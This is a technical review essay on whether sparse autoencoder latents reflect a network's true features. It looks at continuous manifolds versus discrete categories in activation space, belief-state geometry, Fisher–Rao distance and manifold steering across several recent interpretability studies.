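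Even if a network's features were atomic, its SAE latents might not match them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. None recovered the full set. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the median cosine between a latent and its closest true direction was only 0.5 to 0.7, an angle of 46° to 60°. About ten times as many latents as true features were active. The experiment covered only ten of 165 planned settings and concerned features that systematically occur together, so other conditions may give better results. Still, it shows that good reconstruction is not enough to establish that the latents are the network's own features.

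### Three ways to represent a circle

Bhalla and colleagues explain many of these problems by treating latents as pieces of manifolds. In their model of activations as sums of points from manifolds, an atomic feature is the special case of a ray. A category could be a finite set of points, although their work concentrates on curves and surfaces. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

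- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point. For a circle, two perpendicular latents can act as coordinate axes.
- Shattering: each latent covers its own part of the manifold, with little overlap. Eight latents might each cover an eighth of the circle.
- Dilution: many latents cover overlapping parts, and several are active at every point.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Bhalla and colleagues compare tiling to place cells in the brain, each of which is active when an animal is in a particular location.

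They prove that capture is possible for a manifold in a flat space of k dimensions if the dictionary contains k directions that span this space, the reconstruction error is small, and any two directions in the dictionary have a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, this limit is 1/3. A dictionary that tiles the circle with eight directions exceeds the limit, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.71.

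The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that allows negative strengths. Standard SAEs allow only positive strengths, so two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions. A circle around the origin would need at least three latents.

To see which of the three cases occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional activations from 48 known shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations and allowed between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once.

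The SAEs shattered the shapes when few latents were active and moved into dilution when many were. The score for capture peaked in between, near four active latents, which is the number of shapes in each activation. Even there, capture cannot have been complete, because four of these shapes together need ten or eleven dimensions on average, and four latents can span only four dimensions.

None of the shapes was a set of separate points. The line segment was the closest to an atomic feature, but Bhalla and colleagues centred every shape on the origin, so the segment included negative strengths. The 48 shapes required 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available. By the paper's definition, superposition begins only when the total exceeds the number of available dimensions, so the test had no superposition and real networks may be harder cases.

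### Grouping latents by when they are active

If many latents cover one manifold, we need a way to find out which belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each latent i as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and assigns each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents are active together more often than their individual rates and the other latents would explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

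Suppose there are only two latents, each active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they are active together on 1% of inputs and the coupling is 0. If they are active together on 5%, the coupling is 0.71, and if they are active together on 0.1%, it is −0.63.

| Case | Number of latents in the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the dimension of the flat space | Mostly positive |
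| Shattering | Many more | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Mixed |

An unordered category can produce the same pattern as shattering. If most texts mention only one breed of dog, latents for poodles and spaniels will rarely be active together, just like latents for different parts of a circle. The method for finding groups ignores the sign of the couplings, so it can put either set of latents into one group. Bhalla and colleagues then check that the group's activity has few dimensions, but a category with three or four values would also pass this check.

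### Weekdays and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each, and tested them on concepts such as temperature, age, colour, years and weekdays. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the variation the latents reconstructed together. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupied, so the SAEs had not captured the manifolds compactly. They classify this as dilution.

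Individual latents responded to limited parts of a concept, with different latents responding to different weekdays. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to a final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent at the cold end of the temperature curve is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and another at the hot end has a label about extreme heat. From the labels alone, we would probably list them as two atomic features. An SAE can therefore divide a continuous concept into latents that look like separate concepts.

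Different SAEs also divided the concepts differently. The directions of their latents matched only weakly, but the SAEs agreed closely when Bhalla and colleagues compared the latents' activity on a single manifold. If latents were the network's own atoms, we would expect them to match more closely across SAEs.

Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents on a small set of nine, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often latents were active together both separated the three concepts clearly. Cosine similarity between the latents' directions did not, even though Engels and colleagues had used it to find the weekday circle. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one related to measurement error and uncertainty in scientific texts.

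Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model between values. They averaged the activations for each value, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and chose evenly spaced points on the straight line between two averages. They moved a prompt's activation to each point and recorded the probabilities of possible answers. The probabilities changed smoothly from one day to the next. This shows that the activations affect the answer, but it is weak evidence that weekdays are continuous, since probabilities could also change smoothly between two unrelated answers.

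### Stars on a sphere

Researchers can just as easily mistake separate points for a continuous shape. A flexible curve can pass exactly through any finite set of averages, in any order, and a nearest-neighbour graph can join clusters that have nothing between them. A stricter check is to leave out one value and predict it from the rest. This can work for days arranged on a circle, but not for the corners of a regular simplex.

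In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) used this check on 188 named objects in the night sky: 85 bright stars, 88 constellations and 15 others, such as galaxies and nebulae. They put each name into 25 prompts like "the closest constellation to X is" and recorded the activations of seven open models. They reduced each activation to its coordinates on the eight main axes of variation and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a sphere. To predict each object's position, they fitted the map on the other 187.

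In all but one model, the predictions were clearly better than chance. The best results explained 65% to 85% of the variance, depending on the model, with median errors of 12° to 21°. A circle with a 12° radius covers about 1% of the sky, and one with a 21° radius about 3%. If the objects were evenly spread, two to six others would lie within these distances of any given star. The map therefore gives the right region of the sky but is often too coarse to separate neighbours.

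Berdnikov and Liokumovich also compared the sphere with a flat star chart. A flat chart has to cut the sky somewhere, so neighboring stars on opposite sides of the cut end up far apart. They found no sign of such a cut in the activations. They describe the result as the first curved feature manifold of more than one dimension that cannot be split into simpler ones.

The stars are still separate objects. Sirius and Betelgeuse have positions on the sphere, but no object has to exist halfway between them. The study shows that the names have neighbours in two dimensions, as weekdays do in one, but not that the models use the space between the names. In many of the models, the main axis of variation separated stars from constellations, so this division into types was more prominent than the sphere.

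The prediction test is also easier than it looks, because leaving out Sirius still keeps its constellation, Canis Major, in the data. Leaving out whole regions of the sky would be a harder test. The result also depends on the prompts, since the sphere almost disappeared from the eight main axes with general prompts such as "X is known for". Prompts about nearby objects prepare the model to name a neighbour, so stars with the same neighbours might have similar activations for that reason alone. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what role the sphere has, since the models have much more accurate information about the coordinates than the activations in this test suggest.

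### Positions that switch on and off

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite combination, a continuous quantity that looks discrete. Miao, Zhou and colleagues studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a three-dimensional shape into a set of short vectors, each corresponding to a point on the shape, and then reconstructs it. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on the vectors from 53,000 objects, with eight latents active per vector on average.

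Three coordinates would be enough to give a point's position, but most of the latents were active in stripes or regions along one axis. They seemed to record whether a point was in a region rather than how far along the axis it was.

Miao and colleagues then removed latents gradually, in steps of 5%, and measured the error in the reconstructed shape. They did this 848,000 times, with 16 latents for each object. The error typically changed little at first, rose quickly over a short interval and then levelled off. Latents with larger effects had sharper transitions. As they removed a latent, parts of the shape disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding along the object. They conclude that the network represents position with nearly discrete states.

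Tiling could also explain this result. Suppose the network represents position as a continuous circle, and a latent with the direction (1, 0) covers the part around the point (1, 0). Removing half of the latent moves the activation to (0.5, 0), and removing all of it moves the activation to (0, 0). Neither point is another position on the circle, so we would not expect the shape to slide even if the representation were continuous. The sharp transitions show that the decoder responds nonlinearly, which could also happen with a continuous representation.

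Miao and colleagues replaced one latent with another that covered a different region, and parts of the shape moved to that region without changing form. It would be more informative to make the same replacement gradually, between latents for neighbouring regions. A continuous representation might make the parts slide, while separate states should make them jump. The stripes may also have a simpler source, because the network receives each point's coordinates in an encoded form, which the latents may partly reproduce.

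### Telling points from curves

One way to distinguish separate values from a continuum is to sample more values. Evenly spaced neighbouring points on a circle of radius 1 are 0.87 apart if there are seven of them, 0.52 if there are twelve and 0.06 if there are a hundred. With temperature or colour, we can keep adding values and see whether they fill the gaps. Collecting more sentences about the same values would only make the existing clusters denser.

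Weekdays are a harder case because there are only seven. Bhalla and colleagues used 420 prompts that combined a day with a time, which could reveal positions between days. But Gupta and colleagues found that unrelated phrases can shift a day's activation as much as a time does. Scatter from context can also hide a real gap. If a gap remains after denser sampling, that is good evidence that the sampled inputs form separate groups, but the model might still produce sensible output from an activation placed in the gap.

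We can also link all points closer than some distance r and count the connected pieces as r grows. Seven tight clusters would stay separate over a wide range of r and join at about 0.87. A hundred evenly spaced points would already form one piece at 0.07. Checking the whole range of r is safer than choosing one value or fixing the number of neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues discuss this kind of graph for SAEs that represent concepts as points. If the points lie within ε of the manifolds and leave no gaps larger than ε, and the manifolds are at least δ apart, each manifold forms exactly one piece for r between 2ε and δ − 2ε.

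This count fails if other concepts are present at the same time. Seven weekdays in two languages could form 14 pieces, none of which corresponds to a weekday alone. Bhalla and colleagues prove more generally that points representing whole activations lie away from the individual manifolds that were added together. We would therefore have to isolate the weekday part before counting. Even then, a single connected piece could be a chain of overlapping clouds instead of a curve.

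Which latents are active together provides a different kind of evidence. Suppose seven latents are centred on the weekdays, each with the threshold of 0.8 from the earlier example. An activation exactly at a weekday activates one latent, but if every position on the circle could occur, 43% of positions would activate two neighbouring latents. If only neighbouring latents are active together, that would therefore suggest a line or a circle, while the latents of an unordered category should show no such pattern. But clouds that overlap with their neighbours would have the same effect, so this test is better at finding neighbours than at establishing continuity. The result also depends on the SAE, because with perfect shattering no two latents are active together even on a true circle.

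Finally, we can move an activation from one value to another and observe the model's answers. Unlike the other tests, this shows what the model does between the values. However, the activations in between may never occur naturally, so a sensible answer does not show that real inputs produce them. To learn anything specific about neighbouring values, we would have to compare the path from Wednesday to Thursday with paths between values that have no order.

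### Grouping directions into blocks

If SAEs break up manifolds because each latent has only one direction, we could give each unit several. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers. These divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions and allow only a few blocks to be active at once, but the coordinates within an active block can vary freely. A circle can then occupy one block of two directions. The block's activity shows that the concept is present, and its coordinates show where on the circle the activation lies.

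The simplest version calculates the coordinates in every block, keeps the blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the others to zero. A second version requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular. A third shortens every block by a fixed amount and drops those that reach zero. For example, shortening the block (3, 4) by 1 reduces its length from 5 to 4 and gives (2.4, 3.2), which has the same direction, so the position on a circle is preserved.

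Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial data made by summing known shapes. Some concepts were single directions, and others were circles, spheres or tori. The best block for each concept reconstructed 93% to 97% of its variance, depending on the version. An ordinary SAE reached about 53%, and the best possible result was 99%. These figures combine both kinds of concept, so they do not isolate the method's effect on atomic features.

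A block of size one can represent an atomic feature, but it covers a whole line through the origin, including negative strengths, because its length is the absolute value of its single coordinate. An atomic feature needs only half of that line. Two features that point in opposite directions and never occur together (perhaps "singular" and "plural") could therefore share one block, whereas an ordinary SAE with positive strengths would use two latents.

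In practice, all blocks in a featurizer have the same size, so an atomic feature may end up in a block with room for many directions. If it has the block to itself, it uses one direction and the rest go unused. But the sparsity rule counts active blocks, not the directions used within them. Sixteen unrelated atomic features that never occur together could therefore share a block of 16 directions without raising the count, and would look like one concept with 16 dimensions. This is the opposite of the problem with SAEs, which tend to split continuous concepts. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that large blocks score better on reconstruction alone, so they compare block sizes by how compactly the whole description encodes the activations. By this measure, blocks described the image model DINOv3 better than single directions did.

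Earlier researchers found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle, and an SAE later found more of these curve detectors. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that their method represents the whole rotation with a single block. As a curve turns, some of the block's coordinates go through one cycle and others through two or more. The researchers therefore interpret the separate detectors as partial readings of one continuous structure.

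Fel and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions concepts typically have, using the stable rank, which is roughly the total variance in a block divided by the variance along its main axis. It is 1 if the activations vary along one line and 2 if they vary equally in two directions. In DINOv3, blocks with 16 directions rarely had a stable rank above 4, and the average over 32,000 concepts was between two and four. They conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional.

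A multidimensional block can still be discrete, however. Four equally common categories at the corners of a regular tetrahedron vary equally in three directions and have a stable rank of 3 after centring, the same as points spread evenly over a sphere. Fel and colleagues describe the activations in their blocks as dense, connected clouds, which is better evidence of continuity than the stable rank. We would still have to check whether an individual block's cloud breaks into clusters once the effects of context are removed.

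## What lies between two categories in activation space?

Suppose the activation for "cat" is (1, 0) and for "dog" is (0, 1). The midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), could mean at least four things.

| Reading | Input that might produce it | Effect of further information |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "Their pet is either a cat or a dog" | "It barked" moves the activation to "dog" |
| Graded membership | A photograph of a fox, which has a dog's build and a cat's slit pupils | A sharper photograph leaves it in place |
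| Both present | "They have a cat and a dog" | "The dog barked" does not remove the cat |
| Unreachable state | None | None, because no input leads there |

The position of the point does not settle whether it represents one animal that could be either a cat or a dog, or both animals. If the features of a text add up, "a cat and a dog" has the activation (1, 1), which points in the same direction as (0.5, 0.5), and many networks rescale activations to a standard length before using them, which removes the difference. The model's prediction of the next word may not settle the question either. Suppose one story is about a family with a single pet, either a cat or a dog, and another is about a family with both. If each story continues with "The first to greet me was the", a model could reasonably give "cat" and "dog" equal probabilities in both.

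### Degrees of belief

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied uncertainty with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has an unobserved state that changes at random and produces visible tokens with probabilities that depend on that state.

Suppose the hidden state is "cat" or "dog", the token "sleeps" has probability 0.6 for a cat and 0.2 for a dog, and the state switches with probability 0.1 after each token. An observer who starts with even probabilities and sees "sleeps" should give "cat" a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Allowing for a switch reduces this to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The pair (0.70, 0.30) is the observer's belief state. In general, after a token x, the belief state η becomes

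η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of producing x while moving from one state to another. Belief states about two categories lie on a line segment, those about three in a triangle and those about four in a tetrahedron. The corners represent certainty.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three tokens. For every input, they calculated the ideal belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final layer to these three probabilities. The ideal belief states form a fractal inside the triangle of possible belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced it with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The pattern also appeared for inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the belief states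 among the inputs and fitted the map again, it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

Linear maps preserve proportions along straight lines, so a good linear fit is evidence that an even mixture of two categories lies halfway between them in the part of the activation that the map depends on. As with the four seasons, the fit does not show that the categories are equally far apart in the activations.

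A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues recovered belief states from the network and measured the distances between them. Distances between the ideal belief states explained 95% of the variance in these measurements, and distances between the next-bit probabilities explained 31%. The network therefore represents beliefs differently even when they imply the same probabilities for the next bit, probably because the differences will affect later predictions. This structure appeared only in the combined activations from all layers.

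A manifold account suits degrees of belief about a category, even when the category itself has only separate values. The points that represent certainty about a value may never appear in the data. In the cat and dog example, even an endless run of "sleeps" would raise the probability of a cat to only 0.86, because the animal might have just switched, so the network would never need an activation for certainty. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also restricts its theory to distributions in which every probability is positive, since the full simplex is not smooth at its edges and corners. This restriction excludes the points where the animal is definitely a cat or definitely a dog.

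Shai and colleagues used processes with at most five hidden states and three tokens, and they did not test whether the network uses its belief states. They also note that natural language would need a simplex with more dimensions than the activations have, so a language model could only store a compressed version of it.

### Beliefs in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer each process from the prompt. Near the end of the sequences, linear probes at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the ideal belief states.

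A model can show part of this fit without having learned the process. Balcells and colleagues also used sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. The activations on these sequences still predicted, surprisingly well, the beliefs that an observer of the original process would have formed from the same letters. The original sequences gave a better fit in most cases, and this difference is more informative than the fit alone.

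Balcells and colleagues then moved the activations at the last ten letters to the positions for other belief states. In the later layers, this shifted the predictions towards those implied by the new beliefs, sometimes as accurately as the unmodified model predicted from its own context. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. The experiment supports reading intermediate points as uncertainty, because they led the models to make intermediate predictions. However, next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so an intervention on one also changes the other. It remains unclear whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

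Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used a more realistic setting. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated SAE latents. The active latent stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a small transformer on the documents and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer. A linear probe explained 49% of the variance and identified the active latent 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

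A control model reached 41% when trained on text in which the active latent could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight states, and only the remaining eight percentage points could reflect the order in which they occur.

Jerpelea also looked at the arrangement of the states themselves, rather than the arrangement of beliefs about them. Averaging all the activations for a state can produce a false ring, because the activations just after a switch still contain information about the previous state, which is always a neighbour. Jerpelea therefore used only the text before the first switch. A circle in the correct order then explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Eight equidistant points would give 2/7, or 29%, for every order, so the ring is a modest distortion of a regular simplex.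 It still suggests that unrelated categories can end up closer together just because one tends to follow another.

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text in advance, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of SAE latents whose combined activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, and selected 13 candidates. Latents that tile a structure could produce the same shape without representing a mixture, so Levinson tested whether position in the shape predicts the next token better than the best single latent does. Five of the 13 groups passed near the corners, in the interior or both. Position had no advantage in the values reported for three random groups.

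Only the interior test is directly relevant to intermediate activations. Three separate clusters could also pass the test near the corners, because two coordinates can distinguish three categories and a single latent may distinguish only one of them from the rest. The group with the best evidence from steering seems to distinguish first, second and third person. It passed the test near the corners but failed the interior test, and one of its three corners had no recognisable meaning. Levinson describes the results as preliminary.

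### How far apart are two degrees of belief?

The Fisher–Rao distance measures how different two probability distributions p and q are:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

If we take the square root of every probability, each distribution becomes a vector of length 1. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the Fisher-Rao distance between the distributions is twice that angle.

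With two categories, certainty about a cat is (1, 0) and certainty about a dog is (0, 1). Both products are 0, so the distance between these points is 2 arccos(0) = π. For the even mixture (0.5, 0.5), the sum with either point is √0.5, so its distance from each is 2 arccos(√0.5) = π/2. The mixture is therefore exactly halfway along the shortest path between them.

Fisher–Rao distance spaces other mixtures differently from a straight line. A change from 50% to 60% covers 0.20, while a change from 90% to 100% covers 0.64, because it rules out a possibility. The mixture (0.9, 0.1) is a tenth of the way from cat to dog on a straight line, but a fifth of the way by Fisher–Rao distance. The probes in the belief-state experiments used straight lines, so their good fits are not evidence that activations follow the Fisher–Rao distance.

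With more categories, every pair of corners is still π apart, so the categories have the discrete metric multiplied by π, and continuous paths of belief connect them. The path-length theorem of Modell and colleagues, which reduced to 0 = 0 for four separate classes of animal, would make nontrivial predictions for beliefs about those classes. But it would give the same distance between cats and dogs as between cats and trout.

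We can also use the distance to compare a model's outputs. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gave ten language models the same texts and calculated the distances between each model's next-token distributions. Texts that were close together in one model were usually close together in the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. For distances between middle-layer activations, the correlation was 0.62. A probe for eight semantic categories was 66% accurate when transferred to another model, compared with 72% within the same model and 12.5% by chance.

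Picozzi prefers output distances because activation distances depend on a partly arbitrary choice of coordinates, at both the inner layers and the output layer. By contrast, Chentsov's theorem shows that the Fisher–Rao metric is, up to scale, the only metric unaffected by changes of description that preserve the statistical information.

The same metric can assign a length to a small change in activation, based on how much it changes the output. A small change δ shifts the output by about ½δᵀGδ, where the matrix G depends on the current activation. This shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. In 99 measurements on 11 models, the actual shift was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one. Picozzi uses G to choose steering directions that change a target output with as little effect as possible on other outputs, and reports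 up to 100 times less unwanted change. *FishBack* (2026) applies a similar idea to steering at intermediate layers.

But output distances can miss differences between beliefs. In the process with the random bits, many distinct belief states imply the same probabilities for the next bit. A metric based only on the next token would put these states at distance 0 from each other, although the network represents them separately.

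### Both at once

Averaging two activations is different from averaging the probabilities they produce. Because probabilities at the output layer are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, the midpoint of two activations has probabilities proportional to √(pᵢqᵢ). Suppose a model matches captions to three images:

| | Cat only | Dog only | Cat and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption about a cat | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
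| Caption about a dog | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Midpoint of the activations | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint by Fisher–Rao distance | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The image of both animals ranks first at the midpoint of the activations because it is the only one that fits both captions reasonably well. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps the two single animals as alternatives, as a representation of uncertainty should.

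Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, saw this effect in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. They started from the caption "a photo of one cat" and added increasing amounts of a direction that distinguishes dogs from cats. Partway along, the best match was an image of a cat and a dog together. Similarly, the best match for the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" was a black-and-white dog. They compare averaging activations to logical "and", and averaging probabilities to "or".

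They propose an alternative, dual steering, which adds the direction to the probability-weighted average of the items' vectors and then finds the activation that produces this new average. They prove that among all activations with a given probe score, this one changes the output distribution least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their example, probability moved directly from images of cats to images of dogs.

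The result shows that the straight path from cat to dog can produce outputs that fit "both present", but not that the model represents two animals along that path. To test that, we could compare the midpoint with the activation for "a photo of a cat and a dog". The effect also depends on the image collection. If it contained no pictures of both animals, the same activation would look like uncertainty between cat and dog.

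### Borderline members and landmarks

An animal can be a borderline case between two categories even when we know everything about it. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces treats objects as points in a space of qualities, and natural properties as convex regions. A region is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points. For example, if two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too.

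If each object belongs to the category with the nearest typical example, the categories form convex regions. Suppose the typical cat is at 0 on a line and the typical dog is at 4. An animal at 1 is a fairly typical cat, and one at 1.9 is barely a cat. An animal at 2 is equally far from both, so it is a borderline case even though we know its position exactly.

Testing for convexity at a network's output layer would be uninformative. The activations for which "cat" has the highest score always form a convex region, even with random word vectors, because each comparison with another word limits them to one side of a flat boundary. Convexity in earlier layers would be more informative because the processing after them is nonlinear.

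Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, apply the idea to the image model DINOv2. They propose that the activation for an image patch is a sum of mixtures of landmarks:

a = Σ_g Σᵢ w_gi v_gi, with w_gi ≥ 0 and Σᵢ w_gi = 1 for each group g.

One group might contain animals, another colours and a third textures. A patch could then be a brown, fluffy rabbit. The possible mixtures in each group form a polytope, and a patch's activation is the sum of one point from each polytope. Unlike the polytopes of category vectors at a language model's output layer, these polytopes are sets of possible activations, so the points inside them matter as much as the corners.

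Fel and colleagues base the proposal partly on how transformers work. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from different patches, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the results from all its heads, which gives the same kind of sum as the proposal. But the vectors come from the current image, so the corners change from one image to the next. Attention therefore produces mixtures, but this doesn't explain why the same landmarks should recur across images.

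Fel and colleagues also draw evidence from an SAE with 32,000 latents. It explained more than 88% of the variance with only eight latents active per patch, so a sum of separate directions describes the activations fairly well. But the latents were more closely aligned than that account would predict. The activations for the patches of a single image also formed a connected, low-dimensional set, which stayed connected after the researchers removed positional information.

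These observations are compatible with mixtures of landmarks, but also with curved manifolds that many latents cover. Neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object, which could also connect their activations. The SAE required every latent to be a weighted average of real activations, so any component that all activations share would make the latents more alike.

The groups are also hard to identify from the activations. A square could be one group with four landmarks or the sum of two groups with two landmarks each, and both descriptions allow exactly the same points. Even if we knew the landmarks, equal weights for cat and dog could reflect either graded membership or uncertainty, since belief states are also weighted averages. We could tell the two apart by gradually sharpening a blurred photograph of a cat. An activation that reflects uncertainty should move towards the cat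 landmark as the photograph gets clearer, while the activation for a clear photograph of a fox, which partly resembles both animals, should stay where it is.

### Paths through unused regions

The midpoint may also be a state that no input produces. *Manifold Steering* tests for such states with mountain car, a simulation of a car in a valley. A small network receives an image and an action and predicts the next image. The researchers fitted a curve through the network's average image activations for different positions of the car. They then moved an activation from one car position to another in 20 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

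Along the curve, the car in the predicted images moved smoothly over the hill. Along the straight line, it blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place before jumping to the destination. Goodfire describes "voids" in activation space where the output becomes garbled. It also reports that some straight paths crossed the curve elsewhere, so the car briefly appeared at an unrelated position.

The images are better evidence than the accompanying correlations. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along a curve through the network's "outputs", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated these outputs, which are probabilities for the car's position, from the distance between each activation and the average activation for each position. The 0.99 is therefore partly a correlation of the activations with themselves.

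The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B avoid this problem by using the model's own answers to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The researchers measured how far each intervention moved the answers from a curve through the model's normal output distributions, using −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) as the distance. For ages, the average distance was 5.21 when steering along the activation curve and 13.49 when steering in a straight line. For letters, the averages were 2.42 and 6.95, respectively. Straight paths often skipped the values in between and sometimes made an unrelated token more likely than any relevant answer.

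Other methods also steer along paths meant to follow the data. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from activations without labels and uses the same measure of how natural the outputs are. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its curved paths help most where the activations are strongly curved. If the activations formed separate clusters with nothing between them, these paths would have no curve to follow.

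All the concepts in *Manifold Steering* had an order or a network of neighbours. The case closest to an unordered category used arbitrary words placed on a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt listed words visited on a random walk across the grid, so only the prompt made them neighbours. Steering along a fitted surface moved the answers through neighbouring words, while steering along straight paths skipped them. This kind of steering therefore works on separate values if they have neighbours. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with dog breeds or surnames, which have no such arrangement.

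The test would need a different standard for unordered categories, because nothing lies between cat and dog in the way that Tuesday and Wednesday lie between Monday and Thursday. The measure of natural outputs would also behave differently. Suppose a model normally gives either "cat" or "dog" a probability of almost 1. On any continuous path between them, the two probabilities must be equal at some point, so neither can be above 0.5 there. The distance from that point to the nearest normal output is at least −log √0.5, or about 0.35. If we also count answers to "Their pet is either a cat or a dog" as normal, an even split is a normal output and the distance can be 0. Whether a state counts as unreachable therefore depends on which inputs we include.

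A sudden switch in the output is weak evidence that the categories are discrete. At the output layer, the log odds of "dog" against "cat" change at a constant rate along a straight line. If they go from −8 to 8, the probability of "dog" relative to "cat" rises from 10% to 90% over 27% of the path. If they go from −20 to 20, the same rise takes up 11% of the path. When the output strongly favors a different animal at each end, it will therefore seem to switch suddenly even if nothing in the model's activation space separates the two animals.

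A sudden change in the log odds would be more informative, especially after an intervention in an earlier layer, because it would suggest that later layers push intermediate activations towards one category or the other. We could also ask the model several questions at each step, such as what sound the animal makes and whether it can climb trees. If all the answers changed at the same point, the model would represent "cat" and "dog" as two whole states. If they changed at different points, the path would pass through combinations of separate features, such as an animal that barks and climbs trees.
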